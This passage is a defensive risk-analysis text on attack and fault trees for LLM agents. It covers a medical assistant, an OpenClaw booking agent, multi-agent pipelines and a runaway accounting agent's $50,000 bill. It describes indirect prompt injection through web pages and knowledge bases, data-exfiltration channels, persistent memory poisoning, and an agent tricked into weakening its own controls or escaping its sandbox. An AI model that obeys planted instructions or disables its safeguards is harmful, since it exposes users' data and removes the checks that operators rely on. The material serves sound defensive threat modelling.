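In a companion study published the same month, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the tree for medical procedures by judgement. They score likelihood from 1 to 5 according to the technical skill and medical knowledge an attacker needs.

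| Branch | CVSS final score | Judged likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 7.5 | 4 |
| Poorly managed model sessions | 7.5 | 3–4 |
| Orchestration errors | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Tampering with the model | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Intercepted web session | 5.9 | 3 |

The branch that CVSS ranks last was judged at least as likely as two of the branches it ranks first. The judged order is more plausible because anyone with access to the assistant can type a malicious prompt, whereas tampering with the model requires access to its files or training process, and manipulating the orchestrator requires detailed knowledge of how the hospital works. CVSS has no factor for that knowledge.

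The companion study also rates the harm of specific outcomes from 1 to 5 and multiplies each rating by the outcome's likelihood. A missed critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, a corrupted medication recommendation 4 × 4 = 16, an unauthorised procedure 3 × 4 = 12, and confusion between two patients' records 3 × 3 = 9. A hospital could use this ranking to set priorities, but it depends on the judgement of two researchers, who planned to ask clinicians and security specialists to check it later.

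### Comparing four defence strategies

Nagaraja and Bahsi model a defence as a change to one of the four factors. Stronger authentication, for example, raises the privileges an attacker needs from low to high. They tested four strategies on prompt injection and on orchestration errors, where an attacker adds tasks to the assistant's plan, changes their order or corrupts its memory. Cost levels range from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

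| Strategy | Prompt injection: score | Cost level | Orchestration errors: score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defences | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Harden the main ways in | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| Harden every way in | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Harden only the execution step | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Harden both | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

For prompt injection, the first strategy ties each session to a known device. This lowers the score for taking over a user's computer from 3.89 to 1.62, but the path's score falls only to 2.84 because an attacker can take over an account instead. Hardening every way in lowers the path's score to 1.62. Filters and clearly separated input fields make the execution step more complex, which lowers the path's score to 2.22 without changing the ways in.

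The cost levels are too crude to show which strategy gives the best value. Hardening every way into the prompt channel includes the device check from the first strategy plus five other measures, yet the table lists its cost as 2–3 and the cost of the device check alone as 3. This is because the table gives the range of the individual levels, not their total. Adding the levels would not give a meaningful total, because they are ranks. A hospital would need an estimate in money or staff time for each whole strategy.

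A more serious problem is that the tree requires an attacker to control a user's account, computer, key or connection even when the instruction comes from an outside source. Indirect prompt injection often needs none of these, as with the payment description that misled Bunq's assistant. Somebody who can edit a medical knowledge base could plant an instruction there and wait for the assistant to retrieve it when a clinician asks a question. Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion study correctly gives unchecked outside material as the precondition for this attack.

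If indirect injection had its own branch with that precondition, hardening the five ways in would leave its score at 7.5. Under the paper's rules, filtering the text would lower the score to 5.9, and adding a clinician's approval for important actions would lower it to 5.3. So the strategy that looks best in the table would not help against this attack, although the one that looks weaker would. However, the benefit of the filters is an assumption, because the method records a filter as a change from low to high complexity whether it stops most malicious instructions or only the clumsiest.

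Nagaraja and Bahsi also give no credit for monitoring measures such as alerts and logs, or for regular replacement of keys, because these do not make a single attack harder to carry out. They still recommend such measures, but a hospital that chose defences by score alone would leave them out.

### Problems with the scoring rules

The rule for ties errs toward understating the danger, because high complexity multiplies the score of the execution step by 0.44 instead of 0.77, a cut of 43%. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the rule as "conservative", but in risk analysis a conservative assumption errs toward overstating the danger.

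The rule can even make a system look safer when it gains a weakness. Suppose the small example had only its first way in, which scores 2.8 and has low complexity. The execution step would then also have low complexity and score about 3.7, so the path would score 2.8 and the final score would be 6.4. Adding the second, harder way in lowers the final score to 5.7, although the attacker can ignore it and still use the first.

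The same fault affects repairs. In another of the paper's examples, both ways in start with low complexity. A defence makes one harder, and the resulting tie lowers the execution step from 2.84 to 1.62. If the unchanged way in scores at least 2.84 and the impact is 3.60, the final score falls from 6.5 to 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that a harder foothold usually leaves the attacker in a less favourable position. That would be true of an attacker who used the hardened way in, but this attacker will use the other one.

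Even the way an analyst divides up the leaves can change the result. If the easy way in is a stolen password, the analyst could draw it as two leaves, one for phishing and one for guessing. Low complexity would then have a two-to-one majority, and the final score would rise back to 6.4 with no change in the system.

A better rule would pair each way in with the execution step it leads to, score each of these routes by the smaller of its two scores, and give the path the largest route score. In the small example, the routes score 2.8 and 1.6, so the path scores 2.8. Hardening one of two equally easy routes would no longer lower the path's score. This correction leaves all the prompt-injection scores in the strategy table unchanged, so the fault did not distort that comparison, though it could distort one on another system.

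The minimum rule at AND gates has a different weakness. It ignores an extra step that is no harder than the others. Hardening every way into the prompt channel lowers the path's score to 1.62. Requiring a clinician's approval as well lowers the execution step from 2.22 to 1.62, but the path's score stays at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as useful because it helps a hospital avoid "double-paying" for protection. But if an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in and an independent 30% chance of then getting past the clinician, the attack succeeds only 9% of the time, so the second barrier stops 70% of the attacks that get through the first.

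Rating an attack by its hardest step is a suitable way to measure the skill it requires, but Nagaraja and Bahsi use the rating to estimate likelihood, which also depends on how many steps can go wrong. Multiplying the steps' CVSS scores would not fix this, because the scores are not probabilities.

The scores also don't predict well which flaws attackers will use. Hellsten and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between CVSS scores and two measures based on exploitation. They also describe an earlier comparison of roughly 132,000 flaws, in which Tan and colleagues found no clear relationship between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* that CVSS version 3.1 measures severity and should not be the only tool for assessing risk.

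Borrowing scores from other software adds more uncertainty. In the prompt-injection branch, taking over a user's computer scores 3.89, while being a malicious user scores only 2.84. The attack therefore seems harder for a member of staff who already has an account than for an outsider who first has to break into a user's computer. This is because the flaws borrowed for the break-in need no privileges, whereas CVSS counts the staff member's account as a privilege that an attacker would have to obtain. When several flaws fit a step, the method uses the score of the one that is easiest to exploit, which pushes the scores further towards the maximum.

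Some attacks on language models have no good match. Nagaraja and Bahsi had to work out their own ratings for prompt flooding because the flaw they chose had no official version 3.1 score. For attacks that extract patient data, they assume that the model has memorised the data, because none of the four factors covers memorisation. That assumption may matter more than anything the formula measures, because an attacker cannot extract a record that the model never learned.

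They suggest moving to CVSS version 4.0, which describes some of these conditions in more detail, and expect the change to be straightforward. But *CRESS* (2026) explains that version 4.0 takes its scores from a lookup table that ranks combinations of ratings. It doesn't multiply four factors that an analyst could reweight, so the leaf calculation would need a new design.

The trees also give little information about accidents. In one leaf, the orchestrator sends tasks to the wrong place or in the wrong order, which either a bug or an attack can cause. CVSS, like the car industry's feasibility ratings, covers only the attack. A hospital would need a failure rate for the bug, and a separate leaf for a model that recommends the wrong dose when nobody has interfered with it.

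## Tracing harm from an AI agent to its causes

The scores for the medical assistant did not cover cases where the model recommends the wrong dose without any interference. MATRA, a method that Van hamme and colleagues published in May 2026, rates such errors in separate trees alongside the attack trees. It deals with AI agents, which can act on a model's bad decision within seconds.

The case study uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can run shell commands, browse the web, edit files and send messages. A developer who runs a small online booking service uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent takes instructions from the developer through the messaging app Telegram, and it reads and answers customers' support emails. It can read and change the live database, which the website, the payment system and a reporting dashboard all share. The database password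 is in a file in the agent's workspace. The business is invented, but the tools and settings are real, including OpenClaw's default of running without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

### From a system diagram to a score

The analyst starts with a data flow diagram, which shows the programs, the stored data, the outside parties and the boundaries where data passes from less trusted to more trusted parts of the system. In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway handles everything that passes between the messaging channels, the language model and the tools. If the developer switched on the sandbox, it would contain the shell and the file tools but not the messaging tool or the browser, because those run on the gateway. This affects one of the scores below.

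In the second stage, the impact assessment, the people responsible for the system list what they could lose and rate each loss as Low, Moderate or High. The booking service has seven assets, including its passwords, database, customers and the agent's memory. Customers are on the list because an attacker could deceive them with messages sent in the developer's name. Most losses get one rating for attacks and another for accidents. For example, exposed passwords are a High loss if an attacker takes them but a Low one if they leak by accident. The assessment produces nine harmful scenarios, all with a High impact except false information planted in the agent's memory, which is Moderate.

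At this stage the analyst also chooses who or what could cause the harm. For the booking service, the possible causes are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident. The analyst drops any combination of attacker and harm in which the attacker has no motive or no way to reach the system.

Each scenario then becomes the root of a tree with three levels below it. Directly under the root are two objectives, joined by an AND gate. Under each objective are alternative techniques, and under each technique are the specific ways to use it on this system, which are the leaves. A simplified tree for a leak of customer records looks like this:

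```
Customer records leak (AND)
 |
 |-- An attacker controls what the agent does (OR)
 |    |-- Instructions sent to the agent directly
 |    |-- Instructions hidden in something it reads
 |
 |-- The records leave the system (OR)
      |-- Through a shell command
      |-- In an email or other message
      |-- Through a link or image in the agent's chat reply
```

In the last stage, the analyst rates every leaf. For an attack, the rating combines judgements of how well the attacker's ability matches the skill the step requires and how likely the step is to succeed against the defences in place.

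| Attacker's ability | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor match | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Partial match | Low | Moderate | High |
| Good match | Moderate | High | High |

An accident has no attacker, so the first judgement is instead how likely the error is to arise by itself. The leaf's final rating cannot be higher than that likelihood.

Each objective takes the highest rating among its leaves, and the root takes the lowest rating among its objectives. Nagaraja and Bahsi combined scores the same way for the medical assistant. Finally, the analyst counts Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, and multiplies the root's likelihood by its impact to get a score of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9. A scenario with a High impact scores at least 3, however good its defences are.

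### Leaked records, a blocked database and a wrong update

Van hamme and colleagues worked through three scenarios in detail. All three have a High impact.

| Scenario and defences | First objective: the model goes wrong | Second objective: harm follows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records leak, default settings | High | High | 9 |
| – with a network sandbox | High | High | 9 |
| – with an email allow-list and output sanitisation added | High | Low | 3 |
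| Database disrupted, default settings | High | High | 9 |
| – with limits on queries | High | Low | 3 |
| Bookings corrupted by accident, default settings | Moderate | High | 6 |
| – with a read-only database account | Moderate | Low | 3 |

A network sandbox alone doesn't lower the score in the first scenario. It stops the agent from sending records out through a shell command, but the agent can still put them in an email or in its chat reply, and the rule takes the highest rating among these channels. The score falls only when the developer also restricts whom the agent can email (the allow-list) and removes anything from its replies that could carry data to an outside server (output sanitisation). If the developer overlooked one channel, the score would still be 9. The browser runs outside the sandbox, so the developer would also need to check that it can't carry records out.

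The score understates how hard the allow-list is to draw up, because the agent's job includes answering support emails. Leaving customers off the list would stop the agent from answering them, but with every customer on it, the list would not stop the agent from sending the records to a malicious customer who asks for them. A workable version might let the agent draft replies to customers and leave the developer to send them.

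In the second scenario, a competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the developer later asks the agent to research. The instruction makes the agent run a query that uses up the database's capacity, and the booking service goes down for everybody. The defences are a time limit on each query, a check of its estimated load before it runs, and a cap on the number of connections.

The third scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings that are more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so it also cancels paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue. Both objectives are necessary for the harm here too. If the database had rejected the faulty command, or the command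 had only read data, no paid bookings would have been cancelled.

The two database scenarios need different defences. A read-only account would not prevent the disruption, because a query can overload a database without changing anything in it. The faulty command behind the wrong cancellations uses few resources, so limits on queries would not stop it. A sandbox would help with neither, since the agent has to reach the database to do its work.

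### Limiting what the agent can do

Van hamme and colleagues found no control that would lower the rating for prompt injection or for the model's own mistakes, so none of the defences in the table changes the first objective. Every improvement comes from the second objective, which covers what the agent can do once the model has gone wrong. David C recommended the same focus for prompt injection in general. This works because the two objectives meet at an AND gate in the trees, so blocking either one prevents the harm.

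It also works against errors and attacks at once. MATRA draws separate trees for deliberate and accidental corruption of the bookings, but an analyst could join them:

```
Booking records are corrupted (AND)
 |
 |-- The agent issues a harmful change (OR)
 |    |-- Somebody plants an instruction
 |    |-- The model gets a genuine request wrong
 |
 |-- The database accepts the change
```

The minimal cut sets are {planted instruction, change accepted} and {model's mistake, change accepted}. Both include the database accepting the change, just as both cut sets for the refund included the missing human check. A read-only account therefore protects the bookings from a competitor as well as from a careless command. The table's score of 6 for corrupted bookings, which makes them seem less urgent than the other two scenarios, covers only accidents. The joined tree also includes deliberate corruption,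 which would score 9 under default settings if a planted instruction is rated High, as it is in the disruption scenario.

A read-only account would also prevent the agent from cancelling the bookings that the developer wanted cancelled. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it. This keeps the agent useful, but it only works if the person checks each change carefully. They would be far more likely to catch the mistake if the confirmation screen showed "412 bookings will be cancelled, 380 of them paid" instead of the command.

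A read-only account also fails if the agent can get write access another way. The password file in the workspace may give full access to the database, and an agent that can run shell commands can read that file. The developer would have to move the file out of the agent's reach before relying on the lower score.

In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), the security consultant Christian Schneider recommends checking whether an agent can, in any one session, read private data, take in material from untrusted sources and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A leak needs all three, so they are the three children of an AND gate. The tree for leaked records takes the agent's access to those records for granted, but limiting that access is another way to reduce the risk. If the agent that reads support emails could see only the sender's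 own bookings, an attacker who planted an instruction could steal much less, whatever channels stayed open. Checking for the trifecta would not have flagged the other two scenarios, because neither needs a way to send data out.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The score for accidental corruption uses an inconsistent impact rating. The impact assessment rates corrupted database records as a High loss when an attacker causes them and a Moderate one when an accident does, but the list of scenarios uses the High rating for both. With the Moderate rating, the default score would be 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 6, and a read-only account would lower it to 2 instead of 3. The defence would still help, but the risk would drop from MATRA's "High" band to its "Moderate" one, which could change what the developer fixes first. The higher score seems more accurate here, and the Moderate rating may have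 been too low for this kind of accident, because cancelling paid bookings and triggering refunds is about as bad as anything a competitor would do to the same table.

The score for database disruption is sensitive to a different judgement, the skill needed to cause an expensive query. In the table of leaf ratings, an attacker who is a good match for a step has at least a Moderate likelihood, even against a strong defence. MATRA rates the competitor's ability as Moderate, which is only a partial match for steps that require high skill. The likelihood of the second objective can therefore fall to Low only if causing an expensive query requires high skill. Many people who work with databases could do it, and if the analyst rated the skill as Moderate, the protected system would score 6 instead of 3.

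Accidents and attacks also follow different rules. A Moderate rating combined with a High chance of success gives High for an attack but only Moderate for an accident. The difference is partly justified because an attacker can keep trying until something works, but an agent that handles requests every day also gets many chances to make a mistake. If it gets one database change in 200 badly wrong and makes five changes a day, the chance of at least one bad change in 100 days is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. Whether "Moderate" is right depends on the period the rating covers, but no period is given.

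MATRA's rule for combining ratings can understate risk at OR gates and overstate it at AND gates. It gives an OR gate the rating of its most likely child, which is the lowest likelihood the gate could have given its children, and an AND gate the rating of its least likely child, which is the highest. If the records could leave through five independent channels, each with a 30% chance of working, at least one would work 83% of the time, but the objective would get the same rating as a single channel. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may understate the risk from several moderate paths. At the AND gate, the rule ignores how much a second barrier lowers the risk, as with the medical assistant's scores. This overstatement is probably smaller in the leak scenario, because a single planted instruction can both take control of the agent and tell it where to send the records.

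### Scenarios that undermine each other's defences

Scoring the nine scenarios separately hides some connections between them. In one, an attacker gets the agent to change its own configuration and weaken its security controls. This is harmful in itself and could also remove the defences that gave another scenario its low score.

MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February 2026. It lists changes to the agent's configuration among the common techniques, along with prompt injection and the misuse of tools. In one case, a flaw let an attacker turn off user confirmation and escape the sandbox. These findings support the choice of branches in MATRA's trees. The support is not fully independent, because Van hamme and colleagues used published threat catalogues to build the trees and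 cite ATLAS as a source.

Another of MITRE's cases calls into question the Moderate impact rating, which only the corrupted memory scenario has. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could plant instructions that stayed in the agent's later prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it new commands. Corrupting an agent's memory in this way can lead to leaked records, unauthorised messages and most of the other harms on the list. An analyst could show this by adding corrupted memory as a leaf in the trees for those harms. Its importance would then depend on the harms at the roots of those trees, and its separate Moderate rating would matter less.

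The connection is also a reason to prefer defences that the agent can't alter. The database server enforces the limits on a read-only account, so changing OpenClaw's settings doesn't remove them. A confirmation request that the agent's own software generates is easier to switch off.

### Replacing judgement with tests

MATRA's likelihoods come from expert judgement. Van hamme and colleagues try to limit the subjectivity by using only three levels and recording a rating for every node, so that readers can see exactly which ratings they disagree with. They suggest that test results or operating logs could improve the ratings.

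Schneider describes how to test an attack tree in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (2026). He regards an untested tree as a hypothesis. The tester picks the most important nodes, such as a defence that several paths depend on or one with no backup, and attacks each defence directly, without carrying out the earlier steps. The tester then updates the tree with the measured failure rate. In the OpenClaw trees, the obvious defences to test are the email allow-list, the output sanitisation, the query limits and the database account, since the whole reduction in risk depends on them.

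One of Schneider's examples is a classifier that checks whether an assistant's plan still matches its task and misses 15% of attempts to redirect the assistant. A tester who made only 40 attempts could estimate that rate to within about 11 percentage points, while 300 attempts would narrow the margin to about 4. Even an accurate rate can understate the risk, because an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 96% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. By contrast, repeated attempts to write to a database don't become more likely to succeed if the account lacks write permission.

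Schneider also warns against multiplying the failure rates of successive defences, because one kind of malicious text may defeat several of them. Testing each defence alone can't reveal this, so he recommends trying the complete attack on the most dangerous paths.

### Attacks that pass from agent to agent

The case study covers a single agent, and Van hamme and colleagues expect that systems with several agents may need additional paths for harm that spreads between them. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) had already modelled two multi-agent systems, using logical rules to generate attack graphs. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, like an AND gate, and several rules can lead to the same result, like an OR gate.

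The first system plans trips with three agents that run in sequence. One extracts the destination and dates from the request, the second researches the destination online, and the third writes the itinerary. In the attack, a planted instruction passes through the first agent and sends the second to a malicious website. The third agent then copies the site's recommendation into the itinerary, which directs the traveller to a dangerous location.

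```
The itinerary sends the traveller somewhere dangerous (sequential AND)
 |
 |-- 1. The first agent passes on a planted instruction
 |-- 2. The research agent follows it to a malicious website
 |-- 3. The writing agent repeats what the website says
```

This tree has one minimal cut set, so any of the three agents could stop the attack. The only missing safeguard in Gandhi and colleagues' model is a filter on the first agent's input, and adding it would prevent the attack. But the filter would not help if the research agent found the malicious website in an ordinary search, because the first agent would play no part. The published rules omit that route because they make the second agent vulnerable only if the first one is.

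The second system answers email. A coordinating agent delegates work to others that fetch messages, sort them, rank them by urgency and write replies. Gandhi and colleagues got the system to reveal its internal instructions with one email and leak the mailbox's contents with another. They conclude that when agents work in sequence, failures tend to pass from one to the next, while a coordinated group can offer an attacker several routes and goals. They studied only one system of each kind, so this is still a hypothesis. They also report that the graphs captured every attack they demonstrated, which is weak evidence of coverage because they wrote the rules for those attacks.

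At AND gates, MATRA takes the lowest rating, while Gandhi and colleagues multiply the risk scores along the path. If each of the three trip-planning agents has a 60% chance of being fooled, multiplying puts the chance that all three are fooled at about 22%, while taking the lowest puts it at 60%. All the agents in both systems ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so text that fools one may well fool the next, and the true figure could be much closer to 60%. Multiplying also makes a longer chain look safer. A fourth agent with the same weakness would cut the result to 13%, even if it caught nothing that the others missed.

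The shape of a chain can also be misleading when several chains end in the same harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, notes that different interactions between agents can create the same risk, and that a single run can cause several kinds of damage. An attack tree can show the different routes to one risk with an OR gate, but a run that causes several kinds of damage needs a tree for each kind, with some leaves in common. The survey recommends confirming that the final harm occurs before assigning a risk to the whole system, since an agent that accepts a malicious message may be unable to act on it.

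### Agents that check each other's mistakes

Gandhi and colleagues' graphs contain only attacks. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied the other half of the problem, which is agents that make mistakes with no attacker involved. Their system finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists the official hazard statements. In the version they tested, three models read the same page and the system keeps each statement that a majority of them report. They wrote out the failure logic in the manner of a fault tree:

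```
The system lists the wrong hazard statements (OR)
 |
 |-- The step that combines the answers fails
 |-- At least two of the three models are wrong
```

If V is the probability that the combining step fails and T is the probability that at least two models are wrong, the root's probability is V + (1 − V)T. Adding more models can't reduce it below V.

The second leaf slightly overstates the danger. If two models each omit a different hazard, both are wrong, but each hazard still gets two votes and the final list is correct.

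Tunctürk and colleagues ran each model ten times on nine substances. No model made an error on the two substances with a single hazard statement. These are the results for the other seven:

| System | Wrong lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote of all three | 1 of 70 |

Voting protected well against the two weaker models, but GPT-5-mini alone would have done at least as well. With voting, though, the designer does not need to know in advance which model is best. There were too few substances to show whether voting or the best model is more reliable in general.

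GPT-5-mini was never wrong on these substances, so the vote could fail only if both of the other models were wrong. If their errors were independent, that would happen with probability (7/69) × (30/70) = 0.043, or about three times in 70 runs. The vote actually failed once, so the prediction was slightly too pessimistic, although correlated errors usually make a backup less useful than it seems. All seven of Gemini's errors were on one substance, so a different choice of substances could easily have changed how often the two models failed together.

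An unreliable combining step removes most of the benefit. If that step failed 5% of the time, the probability at the root would be 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.043), or about 9%, which is close to Gemini's own error rate of 10%. A designer could send disagreements to a human reviewer instead, but the tree would then need a leaf for the reviewer, with its own failure rate.

The experiment used saved copies of the web pages, so it tested only the models that read them. In the full system, an earlier agent has to find the right page. If it fetches the page for a different chemical, all three models can read that page correctly and agree on the wrong hazards. That error is a minimal cut set with one member, and adding more models to read the page would not remove it.

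## Finding root causes after an AI incident

Tunctürk and colleagues knew the correct hazard statements for every substance, so they could see which model was wrong each time. After a failure in a working system, investigators often know only the harm and have to find out what led to it. An attack tree helps because it makes them list possible causes before settling on one.

1. They put what happened at the root, with its time and extent.
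2. Below it, they list every way it could have come about, including attacks, model errors and ordinary software faults.
3. They strike out the branches that the evidence excludes. One event that did not happen is enough to exclude an AND gate, but to exclude an OR gate they have to exclude all its children.
4. For each remaining leaf, they ask whether the harm would have occurred without it.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists causes to start from, including poisoned training data, prompt injection and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It also includes the possibility that nobody attacked the system and a properly working model produced a harmful output. Investigators with a security background could easily leave that branch out of an attack tree.

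If no records show whether the event at a leaf happened, the leaf stays in the tree, marked as unknown. Removing it would treat a lack of evidence as evidence that the event did not happen.

### The accounting agent

A case from September 2026 shows how far an investigator can take the procedure with public information. It comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to another program or online service) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the incident, which involved no attacker, disrupted live business transactions.

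Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he attributes to the same report. The agent was assigned to reconcile ledger anomalies for a global financial-services provider and could read and change the billing databases. It found a corrupted null value (a null marks a missing database entry), and when the tool it used to format the record failed, it kept trying to force a correction. Help Net Security's summary has none of these details, so they are less certain than the loop and the bill.

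In the tree below, "reported" means that both accounts include the event, and "Churchill" means that only his does. The inferences follow from how long the calls went on. The hypotheses are possible explanations that no published evidence supports.

```
ROOT: paid calls cost the company about $50,000
      in under an hour (AND)                            reported
 |
 |-- Thousands of paid calls are made (OR)              reported
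 |    |-- A thief uses a stolen key                     excluded
 |    |-- Planted text sends the agent into a loop      excluded
 |    |-- The agent gets into a loop by itself (AND)    reported
 |         |-- N: a record has a corrupted null value   Churchill
 |         |-- F: the formatting tool fails on it       Churchill
 |         |-- K: the agent keeps trying (OR)           Churchill
 |              |-- The model decides to try again      hypothesis
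 |              |-- The code around it always retries   hypothesis
 |
 |-- Nothing stops the calls in time (AND)
      |-- L: no limit on calls or spending stops them   inferred
      |-- P: nobody notices and steps in soon enough    inferred
```

If K counts as a single event, the remaining minimal cut set is {N, F, K, L, P}. Three of its five members, the tool's weakness, the agent's persistence and the missing limit, had probably been present since the company switched the agent on. After that, the incident required only one bad record at a time when nobody was watching, so the system was less protected than a five-member cut set might suggest.

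The agent made more than four calls a second, at about $3 each. If each call took five seconds, more than 20 must have been running at once, so the agent was probably not just repeating one step in a loop and waiting for each answer. It may have split the problem into new attempts that ran in parallel. In that case, a limit on retries within each attempt would not have limited the total number of calls.

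The disrupted transactions are a different harm, so they need their own tree. Churchill blames the agent's permission to change live records. Another possible cause is that thousands of requests overloaded a database that the transactions also needed. As with the booking service, read-only access would not have prevented this.

### Ruling out an attacker

Stolen access can produce almost the same bill as a runaway agent, so an investigator who saw only a sudden rise in charges could not tell which had happened. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who steal companies' access to AI models and resell it. One of them used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

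The records of the calls would usually show whether theft was the cause. If the calls came from the agent's own process and kept returning to the same ledger entry, theft would be very unlikely. The network address alone would be weaker evidence, because in another theft the attacker registered a domain name that imitated the name of one of the victim's internal computers.

Planted text is harder to exclude, because the calls would come from the agent itself. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports a test by the security company Forcepoint, in which a poisoned source kept suggesting more topics for a research agent to look up. An agent without limits made 500 calls and stopped only because the demonstration ended. An agent with a call budget, a limit on recursion and an automatic cut-off made one call. Forcepoint had not seen this attack used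 in practice.

To rule out an attacker, investigators would need the text that the accounting agent read before the loop began. They would also need the corrupted record's history, because someone with access to the ledger could have damaged the record on purpose. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill explains how Mandiant ruled out an attacker, so the "excluded" labels in the tree rely on Mandiant's statement.

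A test like Forcepoint's would have shown that nothing limited the accounting agent's calls, even though Forcepoint used a different trigger. Churchill therefore goes too far when he argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem.

### Would the harm have occurred without it?

Removing any one of N, F, K, L and P would have prevented the $50,000 bill. Other plausible causes fail this test. The company may have had no spending alert, for example, but an alert might not have helped. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data about a day later. If the company's provider worked the same way, an alert based on cost would have arrived long after the loop ended. An alert based on the number of calls could have arrived in time.

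The answer can also depend on how the investigator words the root. Stopping the agent after ten minutes would have limited the bill to roughly $8,000. That would have prevented "paid calls cost about $50,000" but not "the agent wastes money", so the root should include the amount.

The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the refund chatbot obeyed a planted instruction and also misread the deadline, and nobody checked the payment. The refund would still have gone out if only one of these errors had happened, so when each is considered separately, neither seems to have caused it.

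*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) deals with this problem by applying a theory of causation developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The newest of the theory's three versions is used to find the smallest sets of events whose removal would have prevented the outcome. In the refund tree, those are the minimal prevention sets {C}, {A, D} and {B, D}, where A is the instruction's arrival, B is the model obeying it, C is the missing check and D is the misreading.

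The two older versions let the investigator switch off a competing cause before running the test. With the misreading switched off, the refund depends on the planted instruction, so A and B both count as causes, and by the same reasoning so does D. Caltais and colleagues prove that, under these two versions, if every event in a minimal cut set happened, each of those events is a cause. Investigators can therefore look for complete cut sets in the evidence instead of running the test on every leaf.

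The oldest version can give a different answer when the analyst redraws the tree. Suppose the planted instruction arrived but the model ignored it, and the refund went out only because of the misreading. The original tree is D ∨ (A ∧ B), where D is the misreading, A is the instruction arriving, and B is the model following it. In this tree, the instruction is not a cause, because the node above it, "a planted instruction works", did not happen. The analyst could also draw the tree as (D ∨ A) ∧ (D ∨ B), which is logically equivalent. A then sits directly under D ∨ A, which did happen because of the misreading, so the oldest version counts the ignored instruction as a cause.

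Caltais and colleagues defend this sensitivity in general, because the nodes between the leaves and the root stand for real events that somebody could prevent separately. But in an incident report, blaming an instruction that the model ignored would be a mistake, which both later versions avoid in this example.

### Where to stop asking why

All five events in the accounting agent's cut set pass the test, so the test can't identify a single root cause. It helps to sort the events by the part each one played.

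| Part played | Meaning | Accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that sets off the sequence | The agent comes across the corrupted value |
| Enabling condition | Something already true that lets the trigger lead to harm | The tool can't handle the value, and the agent keeps trying |
| Missing safeguard | A barrier that would have stopped the sequence but was absent or did not work | Nothing limits the calls |

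Correcting the ledger entry removes the trigger, but the next malformed record could start another loop. A limit on calls would also stop loops with triggers that nobody has thought of. If the company puts the limit in the agent's own code, a thief who uses the key directly will bypass it. A limit that the provider enforces on the key would restrict both the agent and the thief.

Each event also has its own causes. The limit may have been missing because the developers assumed that the agent would give up after an error, or because nobody was responsible for its costs. Churchill traces the failure back to the specification, arguing that nobody had told the agent when to stop. A database engineer might trace it only to the corrupted value, and a manager to the decision to deploy. All three could be right about the events and still name different root causes.

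*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, presents aviation as the model. Crash investigators almost always look beyond the technical failure to the organisation's decisions, such as those about maintenance and training. For the accounting agent, that would mean finding out who approved it without a limit and what they knew. An earlier edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from March, describes business units that deployed AI tools without any vetting by IT staff, which is a reason to ask. However, this pattern among Mandiant's clients is not evidence about this company.

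Tracing causes can sensibly stop at a decision that somebody can change, if changing it would prevent more than the one incident. By that standard, stopping at "the record was corrupt" is too early, and stopping at "companies are in a hurry to adopt AI" is too late, because no one at the company can change that.

### When the evidence is inside a model

The tree has two hypotheses for why the agent kept trying. One is that the code around the model retries every error, which investigators could check by reading that code. The other is that the model chose to keep trying, and running it again may give a different result. If the model loops on 5% of such records, there is a 36% chance that twenty reruns will show no loop.

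Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends fixing the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, to make a failure easier to reproduce. This helps if the investigators control the model and still have the version that failed, but one reproduced run does not show how often the failure happens. Comparing many runs with and without the suspected cause would be more informative. If 30 of 200 runs looped with the corrupted value and only one of 200 looped with the value repaired, the corrupted value would very likely, though not certainly, be a cause of the original loop.

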